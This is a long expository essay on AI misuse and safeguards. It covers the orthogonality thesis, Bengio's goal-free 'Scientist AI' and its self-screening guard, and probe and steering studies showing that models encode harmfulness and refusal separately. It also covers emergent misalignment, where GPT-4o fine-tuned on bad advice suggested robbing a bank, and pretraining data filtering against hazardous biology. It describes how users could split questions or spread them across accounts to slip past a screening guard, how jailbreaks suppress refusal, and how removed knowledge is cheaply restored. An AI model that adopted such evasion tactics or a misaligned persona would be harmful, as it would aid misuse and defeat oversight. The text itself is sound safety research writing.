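Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that nobody should count on a sufficiently intelligent system to see what is wrong with, say, robbing a bank's customers and decline to take part. His *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An extremely intelligent system could, for example, have counting the grains of sand on a beach as its only goal. He wrote "more or less" because there are exceptions, such as systems too simple to represent a complicated goal.

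The orthogonality thesis is plainly true in the bank's table, since a planner can maximise either column with the same forecasts. A serious objection is that it might not hold for intelligence in general. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2022 that the standard case for AI as an existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. A system that could outwit humanity in every domain would need general intelligence, which in people includes the ability to reflect on their goals and ask whether they are worth pursuing. Orthogonality is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which takes goals as given. They conclude that the two claims can't be combined into a sound argument.

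One reply, suggested by Bostrom's definition, is that a system might be good enough at prediction and planning to be dangerous in every domain without ever questioning its goals. It could also predict exactly what a moral philosopher would say about fraud without being motivated by it. I think this is enough to defend the thesis as a claim about what is possible, but it leaves open whether the systems people actually train would revise their goals on reflection, and in which direction.

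The orthogonality thesis has limited implications for misuse by people, because it concerns an agent's final goals and a fraudster can use a system that has none. If the thesis is true, developers can't rely on growing intelligence to make models refuse to help him. Even if it is false and greater intelligence does bring decency, the most intelligent models might refuse, but he could hide his purpose or use a less intelligent model. Müller and Cannon themselves accept that instrumental AI could do great damage if people design or use it badly. The thesis also doesn't show that capable systems are likely to have bad goals, because developers don't pick goals at random.

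### Scientist AI: a predictor without goals

If intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, one response is to build intelligent systems that have no goals at all. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose such a system, called "Scientist AI", in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They divide agency into intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness, each a matter of degree. Intelligence covers acquiring knowledge and reasoning with it. Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal. A program that estimates as accurately as it can whether a message is fraudulent has no such preference, but it acquires one if its developers give fraud twice the weight of honest messages.

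Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI system needs intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (ways to act on the world) to escape human control in the ways they fear. Their design keeps the intelligence, removes the goal-directedness and limits the affordances to answering questions with probabilities.

The system consists of a world model and an inference machine. The world model generates theories that explain the data, written as statements about causes and effects. It weights each theory by how well it fits the data and how short it is, with every extra bit of length halving the starting weight. The inference machine takes a question and a possible answer and estimates the probability that the answer is correct by averaging the theories' predictions according to their weights. Suppose one theory of customers' behaviour has a weight of 0.7 and predicts a call to the bank with probability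 0.6, while the only other theory has a weight of 0.3 and predicts a call with probability 0.2. The machine's estimate is 0.48. A system that used only the leading theory would estimate 0.6, which is more confident than the evidence allows.

The design also addresses the problem that training a model to predict text teaches it to write like a swindler as well as to understand one. Scientist AI treats a swindler's message as evidence that somebody wrote "your account is at risk", and leaves open whether the claim is true. It then looks for causes of the message, which may include the writer's wish to steal. In principle, the system learns to explain swindlers without learning to imitate them. It also keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder for a hidden goal to persist.

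### The formal argument of 2026

LawZero, the organisation where Bengio now develops the idea, has since made a more mathematical case for it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) requires training to be "consequence-invariant", meaning that no step may reward or select a predictor for what happens in the world after people receive its answers. The predictor may still forecast those effects.

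Their main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*.

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when randomly initialised predictors are grouped by their score on the training objective. *C* is an upper limit on how many times training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a million and *C* were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000.

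The safety case depends on both numbers being small. Bengio and colleagues argue that they are but have not measured them. They reason that a predictor could sustain a complicated harmful plan only by consistently understating the danger across many questions, and that random variation rarely produces such a pattern. They also set requirements for turning ordinary text into records of who claimed what, but do not supply a finished algorithm.

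Even an honest predictor can affect what it predicts. Suppose a trusted system announces that a bank will probably fail. Customers withdraw their money and the bank fails, whereas a reassuring forecast would have kept it open. Either forecast would have come true, so accuracy doesn't determine which one to publish. The remedy proposed in 2025 was to ask the predictor what would happen if nobody saw its answer. The 2026 version of the proposal lets the software around the predictor choose between self-fulfilling forecasts by explicit criteria that people can audit. The choice between outcomes remains, but the people who write the criteria make it.

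### Whether the predictor can screen its own answers

A user with harmful goals can still misuse a model that has none, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025. They wrote that a user could exploit Scientist AI to design biological weapons, improve explosives or tailor propaganda to influence an election. A user could also turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next to reach some goal, carrying out each answer and reporting the results in the next question. The user would then supply the goal and his software the means of acting, which are two of the missing parts.

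Bengio and colleagues exclude human misuse, adversarial queries and the safety of agents built on the predictor from the scope of their 2026 theorem. The theorem covers harms that require many coordinated errors by the predictor, but someone planning a poisoning may need only one correct answer.

Under the Scientist AI proposal, the system would screen its own answers to prevent misuse. A second copy of the system estimates how likely a question or answer is to lead to harm, and the software withholds the answer if the estimate is too high. The 2026 version withholds an answer when the log odds of harm from answering exceed the log odds of harm from abstaining by more than a set threshold.

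The bank's table shows how this might work for an action. Compared with silence, the alarming text raises the chance of a transfer from 0.10 to 0.30, an increase of about 1.35 in log-odds. The plain text lowers the chance to 0.02, a decrease of about 1.69. With a threshold of 1, the screen blocks the alarming text and allows the plain one. The screen is effective because the predictor models fear in detail.

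That works because the screen has access to both the message and its effect on the customer. Suppose instead that a user only asks how customers react to alarming texts, and that one in a thousand people who ask this is a fraudster. If they all use the same words and reveal nothing else, the system can't tell them apart, so it has to either answer everyone, including the fraudster, or refuse everyone, including the 999 honest people. A more intelligent predictor would face the same choice, because the information it needs isn't in the question.

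An operator could reasonably refuse everyone who asks how to make a virus more lethal, because the question has few honest uses. Screening therefore suits rare knowledge that could enable a catastrophe better than it suits ordinary knowledge about people.

A user could also split a plan into harmless-looking questions. Bengio and colleagues left out memory to guard against hidden goals in the model, but this also makes the user's goals harder to detect. The surrounding software can compensate by adding his earlier questions to each new one, although he can spread them over several accounts. An agent built from repeated queries is easier to catch if the user states his goal and asks for the next step, because the query being screened then contains both. He can make it harder to catch by asking only for forecasts and choosing the steps himself.

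Using the same system as both adviser and guard has the advantage of meeting Bengio and colleagues' requirement that a guard be at least as capable as the system it watches. But the guard then has the same gaps in its knowledge as the adviser. Some gaps weaken the guard but also make the adviser less useful for causing harm, as when a system doesn't know that a chemical is poisonous. Other gaps weaken only the guard, since a system could be right about the chemistry and wrong about what people are likely to do with it.

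None of this constrains someone who runs his own copy of the predictor without the screen. Bengio and colleagues (2025) warn that bad actors could turn the system into an unguarded agent, and they also call for security measures, laws and treaties. Their reply is reasonable for a service whose operator controls access and for harms visible in a question or its answer, but it does not make the predictor itself safe from misuse. *AI Safety* (2026) accordingly treats Scientist AI as one layer of protection. If an agent proposes to install a software patch, for example, the predictor forecasts the consequences and a separate layer decides whether to permit the installation.

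### Whether safety is a property of a model

In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI Snake Oil in March 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that, with a few exceptions, whether a model is safe depends on where and how people use it. They compared trying to build a model that can't be misused to trying to build a computer that can't be used for bad things.

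Harding and Sharadin's main example is a phishing email, which tricks its recipient into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may say only that a project has an urgent deadline and that the details are attached, as thousands of honest emails do. The harm is in the attachment, which the model writing the email has no access to. A developer could stop the model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all. In their terms, the model tries to write a persuasive email and succeeds, and the user can commit fraud with the result.

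Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to disinformation. A propagandist could use even a model that never wrote a false sentence, by asking it for accurate summaries of news stories and adding the misleading context himself. They cite research which found that true but misleading posts on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences should be where attackers use a model's output, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses. They also see promise in monitoring accounts, because an analyst who reviews hundreds of past queries has much more evidence than a model deciding about one. This partly answers the problem of split questions. They think attempts to break a model's safeguards should serve mainly as early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. They want outsiders to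 lead this work, since a developer has little reason to build the strongest attack on its own product.

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some protections make sense in the model and others in the system or setting around it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Cullen's claim is about where to intervene, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that training models to refuse has some use. They also make an exception to their position for sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them.

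Narayanan and Kapoor's essay first listed intimate images made without consent as another exception. They withdrew this after a reader objected that a model can't detect whether the person in the picture consented. They still think it is worthwhile for developers to block all nude images, because the loss to honest users is acceptable, unlike the loss from blocking all emails. So a model can be the right place for a safeguard even when the harm depends on context. That depends on how much honest use the safeguard would block and how much harm it would prevent.

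By that standard, Narayanan and Kapoor are right about phishing and about most knowledge of how people think and feel. Their case is weaker for biological weapons. They argue that the relevant information is already on the internet, that the hard steps are obtaining materials and working in a laboratory, and that most of the questions a would-be attacker asks are about ordinary biology. The last point is a good reason not to refuse all biology questions, but it doesn't justify answering the few about making a pathogen more lethal. The claim about the hard steps is about models in 2024, and it becomes less reassuring as models get better at guiding people through practical work.

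The argument also assumes that the model sees only a small part of the scheme. An agent that researches the victim, writes the email, builds the fake login page and collects the passwords has most of the context that a model that only writes the email would lack. A developer can train the agent to recognise the fraud and stop. The fraudster can avoid this by dividing the work among several systems, but he then has to do more of the planning and assembly himself.

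A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download gives up control over the accounts and filters around it. The developer can no longer monitor use, and users can train away refusals. The remaining defences are outside checks, such as banks' payment checks and laboratory suppliers' vetting, and the gaps in what the model has learned. When outside checks can't prevent the misuse of certain knowledge, whether the model has learned it becomes a safety issue in itself.

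## Evidence from inside models: knowledge, recognition of harm and refusal

Researchers can learn little from a refusal about what a model knows, so some look for its knowledge inside the network. A language model processes text in fragments called tokens. For each token, every layer of the network computes a list of numbers called activations, which researchers can read or change.

### Probes and interventions

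A *probe* is a simple program trained to predict a fact from a network's activations. To look for a representation of fear in the bank case, a researcher could run messages from frightened and calm customers through the network and train a probe to tell the two groups apart using only the activations. If the probe also works on new messages, the activations contain information that distinguishes frightened customers from calm ones.

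Even when a probe can read information from a network's activations, the network may not use it. For example, the activations might reveal that a customer writes in capitals even if this doesn't affect any prediction. A powerful probe might also work out the answer itself from other information in the activations, so researchers often run the same probe on an untrained network for comparison. Li and colleagues require that the information be harder to read from the input than from the activations. This rules out further cases, because simple counts of which words occur together already reflect relations such as the one between a country and its capital.

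In an *intervention*, the researcher changes the activations and observes how this affects the network's behaviour. They could, for example, take a calm customer's message, add the pattern of activity that distinguishes frightened customers, and see whether the model's forecast shifts from a call to the bank towards a transfer. If it does, and a random change of the same size has no such effect, the network uses that pattern to make its forecast. Researchers call the pattern a *direction* and adding or subtracting it *steering*. They often calculate a direction by subtracting the average activations for one group from the average for the other. Steering doesn't alter the network's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training.

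### Board positions and street maps

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, used both methods on a network that predicts moves in Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's discs. The network learned from 20 million sequences of random legal moves, without being given a board or the rules. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. Othello has four possible opening moves, and when the researchers removed every game that started with a particular one of them from the training data, the error rate was still only 0.02%, so the network couldn't simply have memorised the games.

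A probe recovered the state of each square with an error rate as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. The researchers then edited the activations to change the disc that the probe detected on one square, and the network's predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal on the edited board. This showed that a system trained only to predict sequences can learn to represent the state of the world behind them. The training rewarded only legal moves, so the network learned this without playing to win.

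Linear probes, the simplest kind, had failed in these experiments, with error rates above 20%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that a linear probe worked on the same network when each disc was described by whether it belonged to the player about to move, instead of by its colour. A failed probe may therefore mean only that the researcher looked for the wrong description.

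Later studies have tested how coherent such representations are. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy. But when Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained Othello models further to reconstruct the board, the models often produced wrong boards that allowed the same legal moves as the correct ones. The models had recovered little of the board beyond what they needed to predict legal moves. The same team also trained a network that predicted planetary orbits almost perfectly, but when they trained it further to predict forces, its answers implied a different and nonsensical law of gravity for each sample of solar systems. By analogy, a language model might predict a frightened customer's next message well but fail badly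 once the bank changes its procedures.

A model can also behave poorly despite having a good representation. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues trained networks on taxi routes through Manhattan and concluded from the routes the networks produced that the networks' internal maps were incoherent. In *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas looked inside one of these networks and found an accurate map. They could identify 99.6% of intersections from its activations with at least 90% accuracy. When they edited the taxi's represented position in 200 test cases, the network chose the correct turn for the new position 93% of the time, compared with 8% after a control edit using random intersections. The network made illegal turns mostly because it lost track of its position on long and unusual journeys. Strengthening the signal for the correct position reduced the share of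 rides with an illegal turn from 8.5% to 2.7%.

The same network separates its map from its choice of route. Beckmann and colleagues found a "goal compass", a pattern representing the destination's direction. When they removed it, the taxi still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations. When they set it to north or south, the taxi went that way. This resembles the bank's table on a small scale, since the network uses one map for whichever destination it receives.

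What a network learns depends heavily on its training data. A network of the same size trained on nearly direct routes instead of random ones had a working compass, but Beckmann and colleagues could read only 17.1% of intersections from it to the same standard. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar contrast in Othello, where a model trained on random games passed tests of coherence and one trained on human championship games failed them. Human writing resembles the championship games because it covers only what people found worth describing. The book concludes that language models mostly have partly inconsistent sketches of the world. A model may therefore know one dangerous subject in detail and only fragments of another.

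### Recognising harm and refusing

Earlier research had found a single direction that controls refusal, and many researchers assumed that it also represented harmfulness. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, using three open models with seven or eight billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.

Models usually refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so the exceptions are the informative cases. Llama 3, for example, refused to tell a user the easiest way to "sever" his employment with a company.

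Chat software adds a few fixed tokens after the user's message to mark where it ends and where the reply begins. Zhao and colleagues compared the activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last of the added tokens. The model has processed the whole instruction by either position, so the activations at both could carry information about all of it.

At each position, the researchers averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused and, separately, for harmless requests that it accepted. They then checked which average the activations resembled when the model accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the end of the instruction, accepted harmful requests resembled the harmful group, and refused harmless requests resembled the harmless group. At the end of the added tokens, each resembled the group that had received the same response.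 The first position therefore mainly reflects whether a request is harmful, and the second mainly reflects whether the model refuses it.

The researchers calculated a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. In Llama 2, their cosine similarity was about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Steering harmless requests along either direction could make a model refuse. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals up to 94% of the time and the refusal direction up to 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models.

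Both directions can cause refusals, so Zhao and colleagues needed a task in which recognising harm and refusing would produce different words. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. A model that recognises harm should say "Certainly", which normally begins a helpful reply, while pushing it towards refusal should make "No" more likely.

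Steering a harmless request along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering it along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". For harmful requests, steering against the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", but steering against the refusal direction did not. The harmfulness direction therefore affects the model's assessment of a request, while the refusal direction mostly affects how it replies.

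The comparison was not quite even. The researchers applied the harmfulness direction only to the text before the question, but had to apply the refusal direction to the whole input because it had almost no effect otherwise. The refusal direction also favours the word "No" whatever the question, which could hide a small change in the model's assessment.

### When recognition and refusal come apart

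To compare individual requests, Zhao and colleagues gave each one a harmfulness score. With *h* as the activations at the end of the instruction and *μ* as the average for a group, the score is

Δ_harm = average over layers of [ cos(*h*, *μ*_harmful) − cos(*h*, *μ*_harmless) ].

A positive score means the request resembles the harmful group more than the harmless one. A refusal score was calculated the same way from the second position.

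In Llama 2, harmless requests that the model refused had low harmfulness scores, so the refusals did not come from a mistaken assessment of harm. Many harmful requests that it accepted had positive scores, so the model recognized the harm and complied anyway. Some jailbreaks, which are inputs written to get past a model's refusals, lowered the refusal score while the harmfulness score stayed high. Jailbreaks that presented the request persuasively sometimes lowered the harmfulness score too. A better link between recognition and refusal could fix failures where the harmfulness score stays high, but failures where it falls require better recognition of harm.

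How a model recognises harm varies by subject. The harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average similarity of only 0.6 to those for other kinds of harm, compared with 0.89 for the corresponding refusal directions. Steering against this direction made Qwen2 describe every request in a test set on hate, harassment and violence as harmless. Steering against the direction for adult content had the same effect, but the direction for political campaigning worked on only 32% of the requests. A model might therefore reliably recognise that a request for a weapon is harmful but overlook the harm in a request for a manipulative message.

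Later studies support the separation, but they also suggest that refusing a harmless request involves a different internal change from refusing a harmful one. *HARC* (2026) reports that harmfulness and refusal directions diverge in certain layers across five families of models. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the direction usually called the refusal direction is specific to the contrast between harmful and harmless requests. That direction had a similarity of 0.70 to a reference direction built from an independent set of refused harmful requests and accepted harmless ones. A direction built only from refused and accepted harmless requests had a similarity of 0.39 to the same reference.

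*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) examined four models, including some that reason at length before answering. Refusal depended on harmfulness in two of them, though only one of those results came from interventions. In a third, it depended on broader moral content, and the result for the fourth was unclear. One steering result also failed to reproduce when the researchers added a random direction of equal size as a control, because the harmfulness direction changed none of the answers. There is therefore good evidence that the separation occurs in several models, but it does not take the same form in every model.

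### A detector based on recognition

If a model's activations represent harm even in requests that it accepts, they could be used to detect those requests. Zhao and colleagues built Latent Guard, a detector that flags any request with a positive harmfulness score. It needs only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples to calculate the averages, and it gives a result before the model starts to reply. They compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to classify requests. The table gives the accuracy of the version built on Qwen2.

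| Requests tested | Latent Guard | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive jailbreaks | 75.0% | 17.8% |
| Jailbreaks that use a template | 53.5% | 91.4% |
| Harmless requests that Qwen2 refused | 91.6% | 50.0% |
| Harmful requests that Qwen2 accepted | 54.6% | 59.4% |
| Sexual content from OpenAI's moderation test set | 21.5% | 92.4% |

The last row shows the detector's main weakness. The moderation set contains material unlike the examples Latent Guard used to calculate its averages. Adding only about 50 examples of sexual content raised the result to 94.1%. The detector works when its builders have anticipated the kind of harm, and new kinds of misuse are the hardest to anticipate.

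*False Sense of Security* (2025) suggests that this problem is general. It found that probes for malicious requests were more than 98% accurate on data like their training examples, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on other data. It attributes the drop to the probes learning superficial patterns. What looks like recognition of harm may therefore be partly a response to typical wording.

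Latent Guard did pass one demanding test. After Zhao and colleagues trained the models to accept harmful requests, the models' harmfulness scores for such requests hardly changed. More generally, a model can become less likely to refuse without losing its knowledge.

### Narrow training that changes conduct broadly

Developers can also change a model's conduct by accident. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that training GPT-4o on a narrow task, writing computer code with hidden security flaws, made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), training on secure code or on insecure code presented as educational did not have this effect. Since the educational code contained the same kind of flaws, what the model learned about flawed code can't by itself explain the change, and the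 code's apparent purpose made the difference.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that training on insecure code lowered alignment scores compared with training on secure code in GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect by training models on wrong advice about health, law, finance and other subjects. They trained one copy of GPT-4o on bad advice about car maintenance and then asked it for quick ways to make money. Its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

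To find the cause, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They compared about 2.1 million features before and after the narrow training, picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen in the most relevant way, and steered the model with each. Ten strongly affected misalignment. The most influential, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, was active mainly on quotations from morally dubious characters. Increasing it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and reducing it suppressed misalignment in the retrained copies.

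Their explanation is that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character when it was first trained on text. Some of these characters are more likely to give bad advice, so training on bad advice strengthens them, along with the rest of their behaviour. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports supporting evidence from four open models. Steering single features made previously well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and returned misaligned models to nearly normal behaviour. The researchers searched a million web documents for the sources of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

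Related work treats character traits as directions in a model's activations. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes "persona vectors", which researchers can extract automatically from a plain description of a trait. The method takes the difference between the average activations for responses that show the trait and for responses that don't. Developers can then watch for the trait or steer against it. Such monitoring may give early warning. Wang and colleagues saw the toxic persona feature rise when only 5% of the training data was bad, before any misalignment appeared in their behavioural tests.

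### Whether knowledge stayed constant

Steering gives the clearest evidence that a model's conduct can change while its knowledge stays the same, because it does not change the weights. When Wang and colleagues increased the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o, the model recommended illegal acts more often but did not make more factual errors. Increasing a different feature, associated with sarcasm and satire, did produce factual errors. An evaluator who saw only those answers might conclude that the model had lost knowledge that was still in its weights.

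Narrow training is harder to interpret because it does change the weights. But its broad effects are easy to reverse, which suggests that they were mostly changes in the model's behavior, not its knowledge. Wang and colleagues started with a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. When they retrained it on 120 examples of secure code, its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. A similarly small amount of correct health advice lowered the score to 0.5%. So few examples could hardly have retaught the model law, medicine or ethics. However, the model retrained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so that habit partly survived.

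This evidence is indirect. A firmer answer would require the same knowledge tests before and after the narrow training, with thorough elicitation both times.

### Representations, intentions and modules

A positive harmfulness score doesn't show what the user or the model intends. A novelist and a fraudster may ask for a scam text in the same words. A model that writes the text anyway has registered a feature of the request and complied, which it could do with no aim beyond following instructions. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) urges similar restraint about the Othello network. The network's board representation justifies the claim that it uses such a representation in that game, but calling this a "world model" doesn't justify attributing further capacities to the network.

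The taxi network's compass looks more like an intention because it directs the choice of turns towards a destination, but the destination comes from the input, so it represents a goal that somebody else supplied. To show that a model has a goal of its own, we would need evidence that it pursues the same end across many situations in which nobody asks it to.

Emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task also behaves harmfully when asked unrelated questions, comes closer to showing that a model has a settled aim of its own. But Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the effect varies from question to question, and that a model's activations before the narrow training partly predict which answers will be misaligned. These findings fit a model that adopts a villain's manner in response to certain questions at least as well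 as they fit one with a settled aim.

Harmfulness and refusal can have separate directions without occupying separate parts of the network. Zhao and colleagues call their result an existence proof and say the two may be interleaved. They are also causally connected, since increasing the harmfulness signal can produce a refusal. In the taxi network, the patterns for 4,516 intersections overlap so much that 244 dimensions hold 90% of their variation, and interference between the patterns caused many of the illegal turns. If a language model stores its knowledge of scams in similarly overlapping patterns, deleting the one that helps it write scams could also damage its ability to recognise them.

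## Experiments that remove knowledge during training

If a trained model's knowledge is too entangled to delete one subject cleanly, a developer can instead avoid teaching that subject. Such experiments also directly test whether misuse depends on what a model knows. A model that has never read about dangerous viruses should be of little help to an attacker even if it answers every question, whereas a model that merely refuses to discuss them may still know about them. Researchers can train two models in nearly the same way, leave the dangerous text out of one model's training data, and measure how much worse that model does.

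### A stand-in for hazardous knowledge

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cyber security that border on hazardous knowledge. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, and the questions are a proxy because a public test on how to make biological weapons would itself be hazardous. One biology question asks which viral vector carries genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells, which a gene therapist also needs to know. According to *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), the benchmark's creators removed operationally sensitive information before releasing it. A high score therefore shows that a model knows the facts around a dangerous subject, but not that it could guide someone through making a weapon.

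The questions are also partly guessable. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest of the four answers gets 46% of the biology questions right, compared with 25% for picking at random.

Developers can lower such scores in two ways. *Unlearning* tries to remove knowledge from a model that already has it. Li and colleagues' method, RMU, trains the model further until text on the unwanted subject produces activations close to a random pattern, while other text produces much the same activations as before. *Filtering* removes text on the unwanted subject before training starts.

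Unlearned knowledge tends to come back quickly. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared an unlearning method, RMU, with data filtering on models with 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. They measured how much medical text it took to bring each model back to the level of an unfiltered one. Their strictest form of filtering, which removes individual medical words and phrases, took 13 times as much text to reverse as RMU did. The usual form, which removes whole documents, took only 1.5 times as much as RMU.

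### Deep Ignorance

In the most thorough public test of filtering for biological risk, O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. To build the filter, they had another language model extract technical terms from the 24,453 papers that WMDP's creators had collected on hazardous biology. They treated any document containing at least two of these terms as suspect. The strong filter removed every suspect document, which came to 8.42% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. The weak filter did the same in the main phase, but in the final phase a second program reviewed each suspect document and kept about half of them. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

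To reduce guessing, the team dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version without showing the model the options together and checked which answer it assigned the highest probability. Random guessing scores about 25% on both versions.

| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, options shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
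| WMDP biology, options not shown | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests, including MMLU | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Nobody had trained these models to refuse, so the lower scores reflect missing knowledge. The filtered models did no better than chance, or only slightly better, when the answer options were hidden. When the options were shown, they kept roughly half of the unfiltered model's margin over chance, and some of what they kept may come from skill at multiple-choice tests. General performance hardly changed. The weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from one reading test, so it is poor evidence that filtering improves a model.

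One weakness of the experiment is that even the unfiltered model had learned little biology. The team stopped training once the model reached 50% on the original biology questions, only four points above the score from always choosing the longest answer. The result shows that filtering can keep a modest amount of knowledge out of a model with limited ability.

More strikingly, the filtered models substantially resisted learning hazardous biology during 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text on the subject. Earlier safeguards, added after training, had failed within several hundred steps. The filtered models' scores also stayed the same when the team trained them further on unrelated text, as a company might do to adapt a model to its business.

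O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps isn't very much in absolute terms. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the computing cost of one such run at about $50. O'Brien and colleagues expect good text on the dangerous subject to be the scarce resource. WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and they cover only harmless material related to the dangerous subject. How much an attacker would have to spend on text about the dangerous subject itself is unknown.

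The team also tried teaching the models falsehoods. They had a language model rewrite the hazardous papers to include errors, then added the results to the training data. This did not suppress the models' knowledge further and often raised their scores. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit hints in the questions.

### When the missing facts are in the prompt

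A filtered model can still use hazardous information that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper, and asked them with and without the abstract. The filtered models performed well when they had the abstract.

A capability score reflects both the facts a model has stored and its ability to use facts it is given. Filtering removed much of the stored knowledge but left the ability to use supplied facts largely intact, which is unsurprising because a model learns to read from all kinds of text. But the test required very little reasoning. The team designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so a model could score well by finding the answer in a paragraph. Someone planning an attack would need a model that could combine many papers, notice when two of them conflict, and work out why an experiment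 had failed. The experiment didn't test these abilities, which may depend on background knowledge that the filter removed.

Rathi and Radford give some reason to think that background knowledge matters. When they asked their filtered models medical questions without supplying any text, the models reused medical words from the questions, but almost never correctly. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. A model this confused might copy a fact from an abstract and still be unable to apply it. Rathi and Radford also warn that much larger models might learn a missing subject from a few examples in the prompt. Such a model would probably have to reason at length, which would give monitoring software more to detect.

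O'Brien and colleagues point out that a user who can find the right paper could read it themselves, so the model adds little. This argument is convincing unless finding the paper is the hard part, as it can be even when the information is public. A company that keeps its models on its own servers could also apply their finding by giving a filtered model access to a database of hazardous biology only when it is working for trusted users.

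*Circuit breaking*, a method applied after training that scrambles a model's processing of harmful text, did stop models from using the abstracts. Combining it with filtering gave the best overall protection, but no combination of defenses withstood an attack that used both further training and supplied text.

### Larger models and protein models

So far, filtering training data has had more effect as models grow. Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. After they removed individual medical words and phrases, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the figure was about one-thirtieth. This is probably because small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can learn from any text, while larger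 models also learn specialised facts that they can get only from specialised text.

Maiwald and colleagues found the same trend in protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words. Biologists use these models to predict how a mutation will affect a protein, and a malicious user might use them to help design a pathogen. The team trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data with and without viral proteins. They compared the models' predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements using a rank correlation, where 1 means that both ranked the mutations in the same order. On viral proteins, the correlation rose by 0.196 from the smallest model to the largest when the training data included viral proteins, but by only 0.071 when it didn't. On other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 in both cases.

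These averages combine very different results for different viruses. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about three quarters of the largest filtered model's decline in predicting viral sequences. For the influenza family, its predictions about mutations hardly got worse. The unfiltered models were best at retroviruses, so filtering could remove more ability there than for other viruses.

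The protection was also cheap to reverse. Restoring the lost performance took more computing power for larger models, but cost less than $80 even for the largest. Most of the relevant protein sequences are public, so an attacker would not face the shortage of good data that O'Brien and colleagues are counting on. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models or the data. They caution that their tests measure performance on viral proteins, and that nobody yet knows how to estimate the risk of harm from this performance.

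### Suppression during pretraining

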